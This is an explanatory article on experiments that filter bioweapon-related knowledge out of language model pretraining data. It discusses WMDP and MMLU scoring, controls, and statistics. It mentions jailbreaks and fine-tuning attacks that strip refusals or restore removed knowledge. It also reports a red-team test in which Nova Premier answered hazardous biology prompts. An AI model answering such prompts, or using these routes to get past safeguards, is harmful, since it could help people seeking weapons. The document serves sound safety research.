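# What controlled experiments show about filtering hazardous knowledge out of language model pretraining data

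## What a filtering experiment tests

Developers filter pretraining data to limit what a language model can learn. They remove passages on a chosen subject from the training text and train the model on the rest. In AI safety, the subject is usually knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, often a biological one. Developers hope that a model that never read about a subject will be of little use to someone who wants help with it, however they word the request. A few research groups have tested this in controlled experiments by training one model on the filtered text and another on all of it, then comparing what the two could answer.

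### How a language model comes by its knowledge

A language model learns from a corpus, a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters. The model learns facts, such as the capital of Peru, because they help it predict the text, and nobody enters them directly.

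This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Many developers end it with annealing, a short stage on higher-quality and more specialised text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented filtering experiment so far, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used about 500 billion tokens per model, drawn from some 410 million web documents, and annealing added 50 billion more.

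Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that all this requires. A standard rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues measured a multiplier of 8.32 in place of 6, mostly because they saved memory by repeating part of the calculation. That gives 8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²² operations for one model. A cluster of 128 high-end graphics processors needed roughly five days for it. By commercial standards these are small models, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make them competitive with others of their size.

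Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It adjusts the model's parameters in the same way as pretraining but takes far less computation. When O'Brien and colleagues later tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, they used about 305 million tokens, or one for every 1,800 in the original training, and each attempt ran for 17 hours on two processors. Most safety measures act at the fine-tuning stage.

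### Acting on the text or on the finished model

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. The model still has whatever it learned about the subject in pretraining, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to answer anyway. Sometimes no jailbreak is needed. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside firm's test of Amazon's model on 120 biology prompts. The model refused 17% of them outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it should definitely not answer.

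Refusals are even weaker in an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and fine-tune the refusals away.

Unlearning goes further and tries to change an already trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge at all. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a method that fine-tunes a model on hazardous and ordinary passages together. It pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) away from their original values on hazardous passages and keeps them close to those values on ordinary ones. Scores on hazardous questions fell nearly to the level of guessing, but the models also unintentionally lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Further fine-tuning on cybersecurity text then restored the lost cybersecurity score. Li and colleagues mainly had closed models in mind, where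 the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and can control who fine-tunes them. This reversal is a serious problem for a model that anyone can download, because the developer has no such control.

Filtering acts earlier, on the training text. EleutherAI describes the intuition behind it in a companion post to *Deep Ignorance*, its study of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Even a fully jailbroken model can give little help with something it knows nothing about, so the attacker has to supply the knowledge.

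Supplying the missing knowledge may not be very hard, an objection to filtering that Li and colleagues raised before anyone had run the large experiments. A user can put hazardous knowledge back by fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could run unlearning afterwards, before it serves the result, but filtering happens only before pretraining. Filtering also doesn't affect documents that a user pastes into the prompt. And a developer that changes its mind about what to remove has to pretrain again.

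A model trained to refuse, a model put through unlearning and a model pretrained on filtered data can all score badly on the same test of hazardous knowledge. They should differ when someone tries hard to extract that knowledge, so the better experiments include attacks as well as standard tests.

### Why the claim needs a second model

Filtering can fail to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter largely from scientific papers and worried that it would miss the same facts in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. A model might also piece together part of the forbidden subject from the permitted biology around it. A filter can also remove so much ordinary science that the model becomes worse at things people want from it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker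 and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question how precisely anyone can target harmful information when so much science has both good and bad uses.

A filtering experiment tests two predictions together. Performance should fall in the forget domain, the subject the filter is meant to remove, and stay the same in the retain domain, which is everything the filter is meant to leave intact. Either result is easy to achieve alone, since training only on cooking texts would remove knowledge of virology, and training on the whole corpus would preserve performance in the retain domain.

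Both predictions are about a difference, so testing them requires more than one model. Suppose a filtered model gets 35% on a test of hazardous biology. The filter may be responsible, or the model may be too small or have had too little training to do well on any hard exam. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs an unfiltered baseline, which is a matching model trained in the same way on the corpus with nothing removed for safety.

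A filtering experiment requires training at least two models from scratch, as alike as possible in everything except the training text. An existing model can't serve as the baseline, because models from different developers differ in size, architecture, corpus and length of training, and any of these can change a test score more than a filter does. Nor can a researcher simply remove the text's influence from a finished model, as unlearning attempts to do, because what the model learned from any one document is spread across billions of parameters. EleutherAI therefore kept the parameter count and all the training settings identical across its models, and it bases its causal claims on that control.

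This is also why so few groups have run such experiments. O'Brien and colleagues ran all their pretraining under a compute contract of $476,000. They estimate that building and applying even their most demanding filter took less than 1% of the compute needed to train one model. The expense comes from pretraining the same model repeatedly on slightly different text, which most university laboratories cannot afford. Companies can, but EleutherAI points out that they have reasons not to disclose their training data, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Some had mentioned filtering for safety in the documents that accompany their models, but according to EleutherAI, none had described the method, said how much text it removed, or measured the effect of removing it. Chen and colleagues' post partly fills that gap for Anthropic by describing the filter and reporting a measured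 effect, though it gives the size of the models only as "medium".

### The two main tests

Researchers cannot safely publish an exam on how to make a biological weapon, so they use a weapons-proxy test, which covers knowledge close to weapons development that experts judged safe to release. The usual one is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that a specialist flagged as sensitive.

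The biology part has 1,273 questions and the chemistry part 408. The published conference version has 3,668 questions in total, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. (A larger total, 4,157, also circulates. It appears in the release announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*.)

WMDP questions are multiple-choice, with four options each, and resemble those in a specialist university exam. They are typically one sentence long. One of the milder biology questions asks which viral vector (a modified virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Others cover mutations, laboratory techniques or the history of bioweapons programmes, but none of the questions asks for a recipe or a plan.

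To score a model, researchers usually give it each question with its four options and check which of the letters A to D it rates most probable as the next token. Other implementations, such as Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, have the model write out its chosen letter. In both cases, the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, so 25% indicates no knowledge and 30% very little. By chance, a pure guesser's score would usually fall within about two and a half points of 25% on 1,273 questions, and within about four points on the 408 chemistry questions. At the high end, Krishna and colleagues report that Nova Premier, a large commercial model from 2025, scored 84% in biology and 66% in chemistry.

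WMDP also includes a collection of scientific papers, which experimenters have found nearly as useful as the questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter to distinguish 24,453 papers on the hazardous topics from 66,360 on general biology. They later reused the hazardous papers as training data for their fine-tuning attacks.

The standard test for the retain domain is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure the knowledge a model picks up in pretraining, which a filter might damage by accident. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for medical and graduate-school exams. Each question again has four options, so guessing scores about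 25%. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would reach about 90%.

MMLU is not purely a test of harmless knowledge, because one of its 57 subjects is virology. A filter aimed at dangerous virology will probably lower the score on that subject even when it works as intended. Experimenters therefore report parts of the test separately. O'Brien and colleagues separate the 53 subjects outside biology from high-school and college biology, and Chen and colleagues look at the chemistry and biology questions on their own. If a filter removes harmless knowledge too, the loss should show first in these neighbouring sciences.

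Tests like these set a minimum size for a useful experiment, because a filter can't lower a score that is already at chance. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family in 2020, the versions with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, no better than guessing, and only the 175-billion-parameter version did clearly better, at 43.9%. Smaller models have improved greatly since then, but the baseline must still know the hazardous material for the experiment to show whether filtering removes it. O'Brien and colleagues trained until their baseline reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and spent the rest of their compute on the filtered versions.

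### The experiments of 2025

Two experiments from 2025, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, closely fit the description above. Three others from that year are similar, and O'Brien and colleagues discuss them alongside their own. Lee and colleagues used much smaller models and distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Maini and colleagues, and a separate group led by a different Li, removed toxic and otherwise harmful text. These two groups mainly studied how a model behaves rather than what it knows, and filtering may affect the two differently. The cloze test in the first row scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to it, without showing the options side by side.

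| Experiment | Date | Model size | Subject removed | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | August 2025 | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to bioweapons development | WMDP biology, as multiple choice and as a cloze test; prompting and fine-tuning attacks |
| Chen and colleagues | August 2025 | "Medium" (no parameter count) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | WMDP multiple choice |
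| Lee and colleagues | 2025 | Up to 500 million parameters | Selected capabilities | Fine-tuning attacks |
| Maini and colleagues | 2025 | Under 2 billion parameters | Toxic and harmful text | Adversarial prompts |
| Li and colleagues (toxicity study) | 2025 | Under 2 billion parameters | Toxic and harmful text | Adversarial prompts |

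## Building a fair comparison between filtered and unfiltered models

Removing hazardous text from a corpus also shortens it, shifts its mix of subjects, and may give the model less practice at answering exam questions. Any of these side effects could lower a test score even if the model had still learned the same dangerous facts. A fair comparison has to hold them constant, or at least show that they are too small to matter.

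### Choosing a corpus that contains the knowledge

The corpus has to cover the forget domain well enough for the baseline to score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues took their pretraining text from DCLM, a collection of English-language web pages already screened for quality. For annealing, they combined 25 billion tokens of unused DCLM pages with 25 billion tokens of more specialised text. The specialised text included 11.5 billion tokens from academic papers, 3.7 billion from Wikipedia, 1.4 billion from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and 8.4 billion from Flan, a large set of instructions and answers that includes many multiple-choice questions.

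The recipe resembles that of OLMo 2, an open model, but includes more scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues added this text to raise the baseline's score on the WMDP biology questions. That makes sense in an experiment, because a higher baseline score leaves more room for a measurable drop. But it also makes the size of the drop depend on this corpus. A developer whose annealing text contained little biology would start from a lower baseline, and the same filter would have less knowledge to remove.

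### Flagging and removing documents

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages, a keyword list and a classifier. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B search 15,231 of the hazardous-topic papers that accompany WMDP for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The same model then checked each term for relevance to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology. This left 6,178 terms, ranging from "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, to "bioinformatics". The keyword stage flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

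The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate how likely a passage is to be hazardous. It scores each flagged document in chunks. The researchers removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105, an estimated hazard probability of just over 1%.

They trained several filtered models, using the stages in different combinations:

| Filtered model | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
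|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42% (keyword list alone) | 9.36% (keyword list alone) |
| Weak filter | 8.42% (keyword list alone) | 4.96% (keyword list, then classifier) |
| Extra weak filter | 0.94% (keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5) | 2.02% (keyword list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5) |

The name "weak filter" is a little misleading, since the weak and strong filters are identical in pretraining. Both remove 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million documents. Other versions used the classifier at its strict threshold in both stages, or only in pretraining.

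If a filter misses too much hazardous text, the filtered model scores close to the unfiltered baseline, and readers can't tell whether filtering doesn't work in general or this particular filter was inadequate. O'Brien and colleagues guarded against this by erring toward removing too much text, which risked weakening the model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences.

The filter's keywords come from a collection of papers that includes papers used to write the WMDP questions, so the filter fits the exam unusually closely. A developer trying to remove a real danger would have no such guide and might do worse. A second exam, written independently of those papers, would expose the problem if the filtered model did much better on it than on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues did make a 1,000-question test, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote it from abstracts in the same collection, so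 it can't serve as that independent exam.

Chen and colleagues used only a classifier to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness, then removed those that scored above a threshold. They tried several thresholds and chose 0.939 for their main result. They didn't disclose what share of the corpus this removed, so it's unclear whether their filter was closer to the 1% or the 8% end of the range in the table.

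### Filling the gap

If the researchers had trained the filtered model only on the text left after filtering, it would have had several per cent less training than the baseline and might have scored slightly lower on everything for that reason alone.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the text that remained after filtering, so that their filtered models trained on the same total of 550 billion tokens as the baseline. This meant training for slightly more than one epoch, or full pass through the corpus. If the removed documents were of average length, about 42 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens would have been repeats. The true figure may well be higher, because a long document has more chances to contain two keywords.

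For the weak filter, the researchers also replaced the documents removed from the annealing text with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. A paper on hospital infections could, for example, replace one on modifying a virus. This was meant to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Without such replacement, a filtered model would train on less scientific text overall and could do worse on any biology exam. The strong filter lacks this safeguard because it discards every document that the keyword list flags.

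Chen and colleagues avoided repetition by filtering a larger pool of text and drawing from it a dataset with as many examples as the unfiltered one. Their filtered model therefore trained on some documents that the baseline never had, while O'Brien's filtered models trained twice on some documents that the baseline had once. A model probably learns less from a second reading than from a new document, so O'Brien's method may put the filtered models at a slight general disadvantage. Chen's method matches the number of examples, but not necessarily the number of tokens. If each example is a whole document and hazardous documents are longer than average, the filtered model trains on slightly less text.

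Training the filtered model on much less text would also lower its scores in subjects unrelated to biology. Both groups checked for this and found little decline, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the drop on hazardous questions.

### Training both models, and the cost of the filter

Researchers have to match the training as well as the text. O'Brien and colleagues used the same 32-layer architecture for every model and trained each on 119,209 batches in pretraining and 11,921 in annealing, with about 4.2 million tokens per batch. Equal totals also matter because the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters, follows a planned curve over the whole run and shrinks towards the end. A run that stopped early because its corpus had run out would miss the small final adjustments, so it would differ from the baseline in its training as well as its data.

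The filter itself needs computation, which the researchers counted separately. Running both stages over all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, including the work of building the classifier:

2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%

of the compute for training one model. The weak filter came to 0.61%, since it used the classifier only on the annealing text. Half of the larger total went on generating synthetic examples to train the classifier, such as scientific papers rewritten as lectures, news-style articles and exams. Applying the finished classifier to the corpus took less than a third. The cost of a filter depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training also rises with the number of parameters. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would bring the filter's share down to about 0.08%.

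These percentages count arithmetic operations, but developers pay for processor time. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. That is about 18% of the 15,632 processor-hours they give for training one model. They don't explain why the two measures differ. Small classifiers often use such hardware inefficiently, and some processors may have stood idle during the keyword search, which runs on ordinary computer chips and isn't included in the operation count. Because a developer can filter a corpus once and train many models on the result, the cost is modest by either measure.

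### Checking that the filtered model can still take the exam

A model that has learned a fact can still get a multiple-choice question about it wrong if its training data contained few questions in that format. If the filter removed a lot of biology quizzes and exam papers, the filtered model might be worse at the format, and its low score would look like a lack of biology knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by giving the baseline and the weak-filter model more multiple-choice practice. They fine-tuned both on 98,764 documents, about 36 million tokens, from the training material that accompanies MMLU. They first screened this material with their keyword list so that the fine-tuning wouldn't restore the biology missing from the filtered model. Then they retested both models on the 868 WMDP biology questions left after removing those that a model can answer from the options alone.

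| | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 |
| Gap | 9.68 points | 9.79 points | +0.11 |

If poor exam technique had caused the gap, practice should have helped the filtered model more than the unfiltered one. Both gained about two points, and the gap stayed the same. O'Brien and colleagues think the models had already had enough practice from the 28.6 million Flan documents in the annealing text. They conclude, on good evidence, that the filtered model's lower score most likely reflects a real lack of knowledge.

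However, the researchers did this only for the weak-filter model. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents.

Annealing, the final training stage, seems to affect how large the gap looks. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models, gives scores from before and after annealing. The unfiltered model rose from 38.25% to 42.97% on the same multiple-choice questions, but its score barely changed on a cloze test, which doesn't show the options. It seems to have become better at using the options without learning much more biology. The filtered models gained less, between 0.7 and 3.2 points, so part of the multiple-choice gap opened only during annealing, perhaps because a model needs some knowledge of the subject to use the options well.

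### Controls that neither study ran

A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, typically sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training documents, so two models trained on identical text with different seeds will get slightly different scores. Training the same model several times measures this variation directly. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks on the finished models three or four times, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues report repeated pretraining runs, presumably because of the cost.

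The other filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* partly make up for this. EleutherAI lists five that went through both pretraining and annealing, and all five scored below the unfiltered baseline. This is weaker evidence than five independent runs would be, because the five models appear to come from only three filtered pretraining runs, some of which the researchers annealed in two different ways. If filtering had no effect, the one unfiltered run would still score highest of the four pretraining runs by chance a quarter of the time.

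The size of the gap is more convincing. On the multiple-choice questions, the five filtered models scored between 34.0% and 38.0%, and the baseline scored 43.0%. Apart from the model with the extra weak filter, which removed far less, the filtered models scored within three points of one another even though their filters differed, so chance variation between runs is probably no larger than that. Rescoring alone also changes scores slightly, and the paper reports the baseline's score as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% in different places. But every comparison uses the same baseline run, and if that run scored high by chance, it exaggerates the effect of all five filters by the same amount. A second unfiltered run would have been the most useful addition to the experiment.

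Neither group trained a model on data with an equal amount of random text removed. Such a model would show the effect of removing and replacing text regardless of its subject. If its score on hazardous biology matched the baseline's, the filtered models' lower scores would have to come from the content of the missing documents.

The 2026 conference version of O'Brien and colleagues' paper describes an extra weak filter that removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter, and less than a quarter as many annealing documents. By EleutherAI's figures, it still produced about 65% of the strong filter's drop on the multiple-choice questions and nearly 60% of its drop on the cloze test. The content of the removed text therefore seems to matter much more than the amount, though these percentages also depend on the single baseline.

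Removing documents at random would be an incomplete control, because most of them would be web pages on unrelated subjects, while the strong filter removes many scientific papers, plenty of them harmless. A stricter control would remove the same number of harmless biology papers. If the score on hazardous questions then fell nearly as far, the filtered models' low scores would reflect a general loss of biology knowledge, including the hazardous part. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest to this control with its weak filter, which maintained the share of scientific text in annealing. The weakly filtered model scored no higher on multiple-choice questions than the strongly filtered one, so a general shortage of scientific text in annealing is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores. However, both models lost the same documents in pretraining, so the comparison can't rule out such an effect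 at that stage.

The missing controls are a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues because their effect is smaller. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a difference of 2.9 points, which is about as large as the spread among O'Brien's four heavily filtered models. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each figure but don't explain how they calculated it. This is too small to be the ordinary sampling error from testing one model once on WMDP, which would be about 0.8 points even with all 3,668 questions. It is also unclear whether it includes variation between training runs. Their other results show signs of such variation. Mathematics scores rose at some filtering thresholds and fell at others, and one combination of classifiers slightly raised the score on hazardous questions. They attribute this increase to differences between real documents and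 the synthetic ones they had used to compare classifiers, but chance could also explain it.

They also compared three filters at several thresholds, then reported a headline figure for one threshold of the best filter. When results are noisy, the best of many is usually partly due to chance. Training a new pair of models at the chosen threshold would have shown how much of the 2.9 points remained.

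Agreement between laboratories can partly substitute for repeated runs, since two groups are less likely than one to have had a baseline that favored their result by chance. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien was encouraged that Anthropic had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods. He also found both results hard to reconcile with negative findings from OpenAI, and called for more research that outsiders can inspect in full.

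## Measuring hazardous knowledge with weapons-proxy tests

Filtering lowered scores on hazardous questions in both of the main experiments. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues measured a fall of 2.9 percentage points, which they described as a 33% reduction. O'Brien and colleagues measured larger falls, with their filtered models losing between about a third and all of the hazardous knowledge that the baseline had shown, depending on the test and the filter. These relative reductions all depend on how much of a score is attributed to lucky guesses.

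### Measuring from chance

Blind guessing earns about 25% on a four-option exam. A model that scores 60% has therefore shown much more than twice the knowledge of a model that scores 30%, because it is 35 points above guessing and the other model is only 5 points above. The reduction above chance allows for this. It is the share of the baseline's score above random guessing that disappears in the filtered model. If the baseline scores B per cent and the filtered model F per cent,

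reduction above chance = (B − F) ÷ (B − 25)

Chen and colleagues' baseline scored 33.7% and their filtered model 30.8%:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The score therefore fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. The graphs in their post show the share that remained, 0.67 (5.8 ÷ 8.7). Dividing the 2.9-point drop by the full score of 33.7, without subtracting chance, would have given a fall of only 9%.

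The formula has a simple justification. Suppose a model knows the answers to some share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score, as a fraction, is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

which rearranges to k = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. On this assumption, Anthropic's baseline knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model 7.7%. Dividing one k by the other cancels the 0.75, so the reduction above chance is also the share of known answers that the filtered model lost.

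Real models can also have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options, but can't choose between the others, will average 50% on such questions. The formula treats that score as full knowledge of a third of the answers, although the model can't identify any of them with certainty. The calculation still gives a sense of scale. Anthropic's filter removed a third of the baseline's apparent knowledge, or only about four answers per hundred questions.

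### Why a low baseline makes the result uncertain

Small errors in Chen and colleagues' scores have a large effect on the calculated reduction, because the formula divides by only 8.7 points. Each score has an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If the baseline really scored 34.1% and the filtered model 30.4%, the score above chance fell from 9.1 points to 5.4, a reduction of 41%. If the true scores were 33.3% and 31.2%, it fell from 8.3 points to 6.2, a reduction of 25%.

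The two scores are unlikely to both be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions, but the ±0.4 may not be a limit on the error. If it is a standard error, the true value would lie outside it about a third of the time, and the 95% range for the reduction would be roughly 22% to 44%. If it is already a 95% interval, the range is 28% to 39%.

An ordinary sampling error of about 0.8 points per score would instead give a 95% range of roughly 12% to 54%. This assumes the two models' sampling errors are independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the real range is probably narrower, but differences between training runs would widen it again. The result is decent evidence that the filter removed something, but it gives only a poor estimate of how much.

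The results are also uncertain because Chen and colleagues don't say which parts of WMDP their questions came from. More than half of the benchmark covers cybersecurity, which their filter wasn't meant to remove. If they included those questions, the average understates the effect on biology and chemistry. If they left them out, the test had at most 1,681 questions, and the random error in each score is larger, at about 1.1 points.

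All of this would matter less with a stronger baseline. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, lists WMDP biology scores from 78.1% to 86.4% for four recent models. With a baseline of 86.4%, a one-point error in the filtered model's score would change the reduction by less than two percentage points, compared with more than eleven with Anthropic's baseline.

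More precise scoring wouldn't solve the whole problem because, by the calculation above, Anthropic's baseline had learned only slightly more than a tenth of the answers even without a filter. The experiment can't show whether filtering would have kept the rest from a model capable of learning them.

Researchers who work with small models can avoid multiple-choice exams. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, evaluates its smaller models by how well they predict the text of medical papers. This measure can show a difference between two models that would both score 25% on an exam. But it is hard to tell how much a given change in prediction affects how helpful the model would be to someone using it.

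### Two tests, two different pictures

O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on a cloze test of 1,076 questions and on the 868 multiple-choice questions left after removing shortcut questions, which a model can answer from the options alone. The scores below come from the appendix that compares their filters, and the reduction above chance is added here.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Reduction | Cloze | Reduction |
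|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 42.97% | | 36.34% | |
| Strong | 35.37% | 42% | 24.44% | 105% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 84% |
| Keywords, then classifier, in both stages | 35.25% | 43% | 25.74% | 93% |
| Keywords, then classifier, in pretraining; keywords alone in annealing | 36.75% | 35% | 25.19% | 98% |

The filtered models seem to have kept at least half of the baseline's knowledge when measured by the multiple-choice test, but almost none when measured by the cloze test.

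Random guessing would get about 217 of the 868 multiple-choice questions right, and rarely more than 242. The filtered models got between 295 and 319, which is too many to be luck. On the cloze test, guessing would average 269 correct answers and usually get between 241 and 297. All four filtered models fell inside that range, with 263 to 288. The strong filter's reduction of 105% means only that its model got six fewer questions right than the average for guessing, a difference well within chance.

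Chance also affects the reductions, each of which has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, again assuming that chance affects the two models' scores independently. The table therefore doesn't show which filter is best. It does support the broader findings that every filter removed a substantial part of the knowledge and that the cloze test shows a more complete loss than the multiple-choice test.

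The opening graph in *Deep Ignorance* uses cloze scores, on which the filtered models perform at about chance level. Filtering had a smaller effect on multiple-choice scores, removing roughly 35% to 50% of the baseline model's score above chance. A reader who looks only at the graph could therefore overestimate the effect of filtering.

The choice of test changes how filtering compares with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test.

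### How cloze scoring works

To score a cloze question, the software runs the model four times, each time adding one of the possible answers after the question. It records how probable the model finds each token of that answer, given everything before it, and then computes an average:

score of an answer = (1 ÷ n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. Without dividing by n, long answers would almost never be chosen, because each extra token lowers the sequence's probability.

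Some questions make no sense in this format because the model can't see the other answer choices. An answer such as "Both A and C" is meaningless without A and C, and a question about the best of several practices depends on the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 such questions and excluded them.

Multiple-choice questions are easier than cloze questions because the options contain information. A model trained on general biology may be able to rule out one option because it contradicts basic genetics and another because it belongs to a different topic. Guessing between the remaining two gives it a 50% chance of being right, even if it never learned the fact being tested. On a cloze test the model can't compare the options, so it has to assign the correct answer a higher probability than three plausible alternatives based only on the question. A filtered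 model trained on plenty of ordinary biology but little hazardous biology could well score above chance on the multiple-choice test and no better than chance on the cloze test.

However, the cloze test can also miss knowledge that a model has. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, but the test checks only the exam writer's phrasing. A model that has learned the fact may still assign that phrasing a low probability, perhaps because it is technical or awkward.

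Other models' scores suggest that this happens often. O'Brien and colleagues tested several open models of similar size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% on the multiple-choice questions without shortcuts but only 46.3% on the cloze test. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat O'Brien's unfiltered baseline on the multiple-choice test (52.4% against 43.2%), but the two scored almost the same on the cloze test (36.2% and 36.3%). Either Gemma's advantage comes entirely from skill at using the answer options, or the cloze test misses some of what Gemma knows.

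So a chance-level cloze score doesn't prove that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. The baseline was also only 11.3 points above chance on this test, not much more than Anthropic's 8.7. The multiple-choice test is a more demanding test of the claim that filtering leaves a model without that knowledge, and the filtered models scored too high on it to support the claim, unless the options gave away the answers.

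### Questions that give away their answers

Many of the answers can be guessed from the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Exam writers tend to qualify correct answers carefully and write shorter wrong ones. On the full set of 1,273 questions, the models with the strong and weak filters scored 39.9% and 41.2%, both lower than choosing the longest option.

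To find the questions with this weakness, the researchers gave three larger models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. The models probably didn't get these scores by memorising WMDP, because the training data of the highest scorer, Llama 3.3, reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

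All three models were right on 405 questions, which O'Brien and colleagues labelled as shortcut questions. If the models had been guessing, all three would have been right on only about 20. Given their actual success rates, all three would have been right on about 179 if their successes had been independent of one another. The much larger overlap suggests that the same features of the answer options helped all three.

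One shortcut question asks about the enzyme that copies the influenza virus's genetic material. The correct option is the longest and most technical of the four. It is also a true statement about how influenza reproduces, while the other three describe things the enzyme doesn't do. A model could choose it for its length, or because it recognises a fact from a virology textbook. So a model may still need some biology to answer correctly from the options alone.

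O'Brien and colleagues also break down the scores of their main models by type of question. The reductions above chance are in brackets:

| Questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% (46%) | 41.16% (42%) |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% (50%) | 56.79% (34%) |
| 868 others | 43.20% | 34.68% (47%) | 33.87% (51%) |

Which filter looks better depends on the questions. On the full exam, the strong filter seems to remove more hazardous knowledge, but its whole advantage comes from the shortcut questions, where its model got 199 right and the weak filter's model got 230. On the other 868 questions, the weak filter's model got seven fewer right, a difference too small to mean anything. A developer who chose the strong filter for its model's lower overall score would be relying on the questions that measure hazardous knowledge least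 well.

Filtering also lowered scores on the shortcut questions, by 17 to 24 points. Removing biology papers should have made little difference if those questions tested only the ability to spot long answers, so they seem to test a mixture of exam technique and biology, some of it harmless. The strong filter removed more ordinary biology papers from the annealing data, which may have left its model worse at recognising which of four statements sounds biologically plausible. That would explain the model's low score on shortcut questions, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

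Shortcuts may have mattered less in Anthropic's experiment. Its baseline scored 33.7%, well below the score from always choosing the longest answer on the biology questions, even though Chen and colleagues included some worked examples in the prompt. A model that exploited answer length would probably have done better. The baseline may have scored low because it had learned little of the material, or because it wasn't yet good at multiple-choice questions in general. Giving the same two models a cloze test would have helped distinguish these explanations.

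### Clues that remain in the cleaned exam

The exam still contains clues without the 405 shortcut questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three larger models answered it correctly from the options alone, so questions that two of the three answered correctly this way stayed in.

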